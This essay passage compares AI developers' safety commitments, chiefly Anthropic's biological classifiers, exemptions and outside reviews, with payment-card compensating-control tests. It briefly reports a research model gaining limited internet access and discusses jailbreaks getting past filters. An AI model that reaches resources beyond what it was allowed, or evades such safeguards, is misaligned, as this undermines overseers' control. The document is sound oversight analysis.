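The May 2026 change had a more direct effect. According to The Next Web, Anthropic stated in its August Risk Report that its models may significantly help the relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same finding would at least have raised the question of whether the models had crossed the threshold.

thezvi considered the new wording a reasonable description of the main danger but worried that it ignored others. His larger objection was to the practice of revising thresholds as models approach them. He now expects Anthropic and other leading developers to modify a threshold, or find a way around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer companies to honor a threshold even when they think it "should not count", because they are likely to rationalize when they are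 in a hurry to release a model. He accepted that rules must sometimes become more lenient, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones. He also expected the companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds had missed, and the restricted release of Mythos Preview supports him on that point.

Version 2.2 also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that its models would then add little to the total danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and make the case to the US government for regulation.

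### Waiting until the safeguard is ready

A company can also postpone the model instead of the safeguard, just as the shop chain could switch off its vulnerable server until the vendor supplies an update. Nobody then has to judge whether a substitute is equivalent, because no system is exposed, but the company loses sales or time.

Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic also sets dated goals for future safeguards. In February 2026, for example, it aimed to develop by 1 January 2027 an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for reporting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed this on 6 October, almost three months early. The company moves goals from its current list to this archive after completing or "meaningfully" modifying them, so a missed date need not remain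 on the list as a failure. The archive keeps the original wording and date, so readers can check what changed.

Anthropic went further in November 2026, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

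*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists Anthropic's measures as voluntary. In April, Anthropic had added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it could pause development even when the policy did not require it. The pause was therefore a decision to wait for better safeguards, not the automatic result of crossing a threshold. Amodei can also end the pause when he is satisfied, a standard that outsiders cannot test.

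A pause on general releases also leaves in place the risks of using models inside the company. By August 2026, Anthropic was using Model 2, an internal model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. It had not run the full set of tests on Model 2 that it runs before a public release. Outsiders can see whether a new Claude model is on sale, but they depend on Anthropic to tell them which models its employees use.

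OpenAI paused work on models that it was still training. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). It decided to keep workloads paused until they met new security requirements. From 20 September to 1 October, it also halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. Its August condition was more exact than Anthropic's in November, because each workload had to meet a stated requirement before it could restart. However, OpenAI both wrote the requirement and judged whether each workload had met it.

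## Would AI developers' substitutes pass the payment-card tests?

A developer that delays a model until its safeguards are ready doesn't need a compensating control, because it leaves no requirement unmet. The payment-card tests become relevant when people can use a model without a safeguard that the developer's own framework requires. In two such cases, Anthropic deliberately exempted vetted organizations from its biological classifiers and accidentally left the classifiers off for about 50,000 contractors. The accidental gap would clearly fail the tests. The vetted exemptions might pass, but that depends on how many dangerous people get through the vetting, which nobody seems to have measured.

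### The worksheet, filled in for Anthropic

The table applies the fields of the PCI DSS worksheet to both cases, with Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard as the requirement. "Blank" means there appears to be no public answer.

| Field | Contractors without classifiers | Vetted organizations exempt from classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse | The same |
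| 1. Constraint | Blank. A software flag switched the classifiers off by mistake | The partner's work "requires adjusting" the standard safeguards. Reasons in individual cases: blank |
| 2. Compensating controls | None designed. Outside vendors screened applicants, many of them too loosely | Checks on each organization's legitimacy, security and past use; monitoring; the option of restoring the classifiers |
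| 3. Original objective | Make the models harder to use for catastrophic harm | The same |
| 3. Objective met | Blank | Blank. Presumably, few exempt users want to cause harm, and monitoring will detect those who do |
| 4. Identified risk | Blank at the time. Anthropic later conceded that a dangerous person could probably have got a job with a vendor | A dangerous person at an approved organization gets answers before anyone notices. Likelihood: blank |
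| 5. Validation | None at the time. A model later searched the transcripts, and staff read 92 of them | Anthropic's own assessment. Results of any test of the vetting: blank |
| 6. Maintenance | Blank. The flag also switched off logging | Continued monitoring. Date on which an exemption ends: blank |

The original objective comes from Anthropic's announcement of its ASL-3 protections, which also aim to protect model weights from theft.

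The contractor case fails at the first field because Anthropic had no constraint to document. Nothing prevented it from running the classifiers on the contractors' traffic. Nobody had chosen the vendors' screening as a substitute for the missing filter. The later search of the transcripts cannot make up for that filter either, for the same reason that the online shop's October scan could not replace the one it missed in July.

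An assessor might not have noticed the gap. PCI DSS requires an organization to confirm at least once every 12 months which systems its assessment should cover. Anthropic's February Risk Report had left out the human feedback platforms, so a tester who relied on it would have tried the classifiers on the public products and found them working. The tester would probably have found the problem the same day by first asking for every way people reach the models, then sending a harmful test request through each.

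The vetted exemptions do much better. Anthropic has a reason for them, designed the substitute in advance and can withdraw an exemption. An assessor would have most trouble with the validation field. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards meet the deployment standard, but the company wrote it, so it is closer to the merchant's part of the worksheet than to the assessor's. The public version is also redacted. Outsiders do not know how many organizations have an exemption, or whether Anthropic has ever refused or withdrawn one.

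### Is there a constraint, or only a release date?

The interim-measures clause in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* applied whenever the company was "unable to implement" ASL-3 safeguards immediately. It did not require the company to explain why the safeguards were not ready, which a payment-card assessor would want to know first.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model on 1 June, but its biological classifier will not be finished until 1 August. It proposes that staff review suspicious conversations every evening until then. The shop chain with the vulnerable server already depended on that server when someone discovered the flaw, whereas the developer has no users of the new model yet and could wait two months. Unless something other than the developer's own schedule forces the June release, PCI SSC would mark the requirement "Not in Place", however diligent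 the evening reviews were.

If the developer has promised the model to a large customer for June, an assessor could call the promise poor planning, since the developer already knew its own safety requirements. The developer has a stronger case if someone discovers a serious flaw in the classifier a year after release, when hospitals rely on the model. Switching the model off might then do real harm, which the developer could document.

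Competition provides a more serious argument. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the world could become less safe. A merchant cannot make this argument, because a competitor's insecure tills do not make its own customers' cards any safer. For an AI developer, the argument could be correct, for instance if its users would move to a rival model with no biological filter.

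But the argument is too broad to serve as a constraint. Some rival is nearly always about to release something, so the argument could excuse any missing safeguard at almost any time. An assessor could reasonably ask which rival the developer meant, what its users would do during a two-month delay, and what would have to change before the excuse no longer applied.

The vetted exemptions address a more specific obstacle, which is that the classifier also blocks some legitimate biology. This obstacle can shrink as the classifier improves. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote its definitions of allowed and forbidden content with help from experts, then retrained the classifier, which now blocks far fewer harmless requests than when Fable 5 was released. Some laboratories that needed an exemption for an earlier model might therefore no longer need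 one. Verizon's advice to recheck every constraint annually would apply here, and the recheck is easy to forget when an exemption has no end date.

### How safe would vetted users have to be?

Version 2.2 allowed exemptions only if the alternative controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". A hypothetical example shows what a developer would need to know to demonstrate equivalence.

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 public users and a filter that misses 5% of harmful requests. One user in 100,000 is malicious, and each of these ten people sends 20 harmful requests. Together they send 200 and receive 10 harmful answers. The developer also has 2,000 vetted users who are exempt from the filter, and any malicious person among them also sends 20 harmful requests.

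| Group | Share who are malicious | Expected malicious users | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 public users, filtered | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| 2,000 vetted users, unfiltered | 1 in 20,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2,000 vetted users, unfiltered | 1 in 4,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 vetted users, unfiltered | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 40 | 40 |

The vetted users receive more harmful answers than the public does if more than 1 in 4,000 of them are malicious. The developer could defend the exemption if the rate were 1 in 20,000, but hardly if it were 1 in 1,000, because the 2,000 vetted users would then obtain four times as many harmful answers as a million members of the public. Both rates seem believable for laboratory staff, and a background check on their employer would not reveal which is right.

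Even the break-even rate favors the developer, because it allows 2,000 people to cause as much danger as everyone else combined. An assessor applying PCI DSS would more likely compare the 2,000 users' risk without the filter to their risk with it. If these users were as likely to be malicious as the public and kept the filter, the expected number of harmful answers would be 0.02. To match that without the filter, no more than 1 in 2,000,000 such users could be malicious. Vetted users would have to be 20 times less likely to be malicious than members of the public, because the filter stops 19 of every 20 harmful requests.

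Monitoring makes the exemption easier to defend. If staff cut off each malicious user after five answers, the break-even rate in the first comparison rises from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 1,000. The improvement depends on how quickly staff act, which a developer can test by having a colleague pose as a malicious user.

The number of harmful answers is also a poor measure of danger, because ten answers given to one person are much more dangerous than ten spread over ten people. In 20 attempts, a malicious member of the public gets one harmful answer on average, and 36% get none. An attacker who has passed the vetting faces no filter and gets all 20. Anthropic believes that building a biological weapon would take repeated help. If it took ten answers, the public attacker would have about a 1 in 90 million chance of getting enough, whereas the vetted attacker would be certain to get them unless monitoring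 stopped them.

This calculation overstates the filter's protection because it treats each miss as independent. Someone who finds a reliable jailbreak gets every answer, just as a vetted user does. thezvi was struck by how much better the UK's AI Security Institute seemed to be than Anthropic's other sources at finding new jailbreaks. A 5% miss rate measured by the developer's own staff may therefore understate the true rate.

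A developer would need to observe many vetted users without detecting misuse to show that very few are malicious. If it watched 2,000 vetted users and detected no misuse, it could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1 in 670. To be equally confident that the rate was below 1 in 4,000, it would need about 12,000 users with no detected misuse. For 1 in 2,000,000, it would need six million, which is more than any vetting program is likely to have. These figures assume that monitoring catches every case.

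The contractor gap was an unplanned experiment of this kind. If none of the 50,000 contractors had misused the models, the misuse rate among people like them would probably be below 1 in 16,000, but the review could not establish that none had. A job testing the safeguards would have been especially useful to a malicious applicant, because the work includes requesting dangerous material. Anthropic's staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts from such tests, so if one of the 378 had come from a malicious contractor, they had an 8% chance of reading it.

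### Where the comparison breaks down

An assessor can judge a compensating control only against a fixed requirement. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one, so an assessor could ask whether vetting was equivalent. Version 3 relies more on Anthropic making a "strong argument" that a risk is low. Zvi's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument is strong, and says that a company can always write a safety case that convinces itself if it wants to badly enough. The worksheet still has some use, because Anthropic still applies ASL-3 protections to most of its models. But if a developer is only required to argue well, it can drop a safeguard and revise its argument without needing a substitute.

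No outside assessor can withhold a pass from an AI developer either. Zvi considered a formal gate before a release the most important thing missing from version 3. A merchant's assessor may be too friendly, but can still mark a requirement "Not in Place", and the acquirer can still refuse the worksheet.

Anthropic used an instance of Claude Mythos 5 as an internal reviewer, giving it access to internal messages, documents and code and asking whether the company's assessment of misalignment risk misrepresented or omitted anything. According to The Next Web, the model took 24 minutes and noted its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. Its review called one passage "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident when it could have described it abstractly. Anthropic published the criticisms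 and called them fair, but did not delay the report to address them. PCI SSC would not accept an assessor built by the company being assessed, but a human assessor would need far longer than 24 minutes to search the same records.

A failed safeguard could also do far more harm in AI than in payments. A bank can refund a customer whose card number a thief has used, and Heartland's insurers put their payments at $30 million. Anthropic estimated in its August report, as quoted by thezvi, that even a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and no refund could undo the deaths. The payment-card industry can tolerate some mistakes about what counts as a "similar level of defense" because its losses are limited and each theft shows which safeguards failed. With a biological filter, the first clear evidence of a mistake might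 be a catastrophe. This is a reason to demand more of AI developers' substitutes than PCI SSC demands of merchants'.

The safeguards are also much newer than encryption. Cryptographers have studied encryption for decades, so an assessor can look up whether a given method is strong enough. Anthropic has used its ASL-3 classifiers only since May 2025 and has already changed what they block. There is no accepted figure for how many harmful requests a good filter should stop, so even an independent assessor would first have to decide how much protection the original safeguard gave.

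One objection to applying payment-card tests at all is that a rigid rule can block a better safeguard. If a law had required real-time filters in 2025, a developer with a slower but more thorough monitoring system might have had to weaken it to pay for a filter. PCI SSC faced the same complaint and responded with the customized approach, which lets a company change the method but not the objective. The objection is therefore a good argument against prescribing a method, but less so against prescribing an objective.

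Zvi also warned that a government that could veto any model it found unconvincing would have "a point of limitless leverage" over developers. He still wanted concrete requirements until someone found a judge that people could trust. He also reported an argument from Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky that a Risk Report is more likely to be honest and complete if it cannot block a release. That is plausible, but merchants complete compensating control worksheets even though the worksheets can lead to a failed assessment, because they cannot pass without them.

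Card assessments are imperfect, so an AI developer that passed the same tests would not necessarily be safe. Failing them would be more informative, because even a lenient assessor should see a problem if a developer cannot name its constraint or say when an exemption ends.

### What outsiders can check now

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) makes a developer's promises legally binding until the developer changes them. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI's framework under the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers, among other things, the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one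 incident.

The law does not set a minimum standard for safeguards, and a developer may be able to avoid violations by promising less. Zvi wondered whether Anthropic had called its roadmap items "goals" for that reason. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the definition mostly covers actual harm, loss of control or a model that deceives its developer. Anthropic found no harm from the contractor gap, so it probably would not have had to report the gap.

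OpenAI uses the same framework as its public summary under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless further measures reduce that risk enough. For each model it considers acceptable, it documents why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Such conditions are the nearest thing to an expiry date in any of these documents. A developer that exempted a laboratory from a filter because the filter blocked vaccine research could record that the justification ends when the filter improves. Someone at the company would still have to notice the improvement, which is easier to overlook than a date.

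The code also calls for developers to use independent evaluators in many cases and to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. The Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore resembles an acquirer that can also do its own testing. Unlike a payment-card assessor, it does not have to approve each substitute before a developer can claim to comply.

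OpenAI says its information security program follows several ISO standards and is also supported by conventional outside audits, known as SOC 2 Type II. The auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Such an audit could show whether staff need two approvals to reach model weights, but it wouldn't normally show whether a filter on biological content withstands a jailbreak.

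### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, explains that a third party must review a Risk Report if Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted" and the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar. Anthropic says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026, and that the trust approves the choice of reviewers. The trust had not requested a review when the August report came out.

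Anthropic has nevertheless arranged several reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of part of the February report and an updated one, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. Readers could see how METR's opinion had changed.

The terms of the next review were less favorable to the reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* entirely on the company's internal version of the August report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it did neither. If a merchant could suppress its assessor's report in this way, it would have little reason to worry about the assessment.

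METR had much better access for its November review. Anthropic supplied a private version of the August report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research. Anthropic had said that AI was not yet speeding up its research that much.

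An independent assessor should be able to make this kind of disagreement public. But METR published its opinion almost four months after the date the opinion concerned, and METR could not record a failure that would have had consequences. None of these reviews covered the section on biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap.

### Proposals for auditors inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.

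Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive such access. The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that six METR staff can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company has no veto over their published risk analysis. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

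This kind of access might have exposed the contractor gap much earlier. An evaluator inside the company could have asked which systems carried the internal flag, then sent a test request through each. Readers of the finished Risk Report could not have done this, because the report did not mention the platforms.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. A bank cannot do that to its regulator. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants.

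Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. This addresses the main weakness of payment-card assessments, that the assessor depends on the client's fees, but it does not cover friendships. The objection that Anthropic can revoke an evaluator's access is harder to answer. If METR published something damaging and then lost its access, outsiders would at least know and could draw their own conclusions. A merchant can also dismiss its assessor but must then find another to remain compliant, whereas Anthropic could end the arrangement without failing any assessment.

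The table shows what each check adds to a developer's own decision to replace a safeguard.

| Check | Must the developer state a constraint? | Is there an expiry date? | Does an outsider test the substitute? | What becomes known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, but it must give reasons for material changes to its framework | No; annual review of the framework | Not required | The framework, to everyone; serious incidents, to the state |
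| EU Code of Practice | No | No date, but conditions that would end the justification | In many cases, during evaluation of the model | A summary, to everyone; more detail, to the AI Office |
| EU AI Act powers | Only if the Commission asks | No | The Commission may | Whatever the Commission publishes |
| METR's reviews of Risk Reports | No | No | They mainly examine the company's argument | METR's conclusions, with possible redactions |
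| Evaluators inside the company | They could ask for one | They could recommend one | They could, while they have access | The results they publish |

None of these checks requires a developer to explain why it could not use the original safeguard, or to end a substitute by a particular date. Both requirements would be easy to add. Anthropic could publish the number of exempt organizations, the type of work that justified each exemption and the date it expires, without revealing to attackers how the vetting works. Testing the vetting independently would take more work, because an evaluator might have to invent a laboratory, apply for an exemption in its name and see whether Anthropic approved it.
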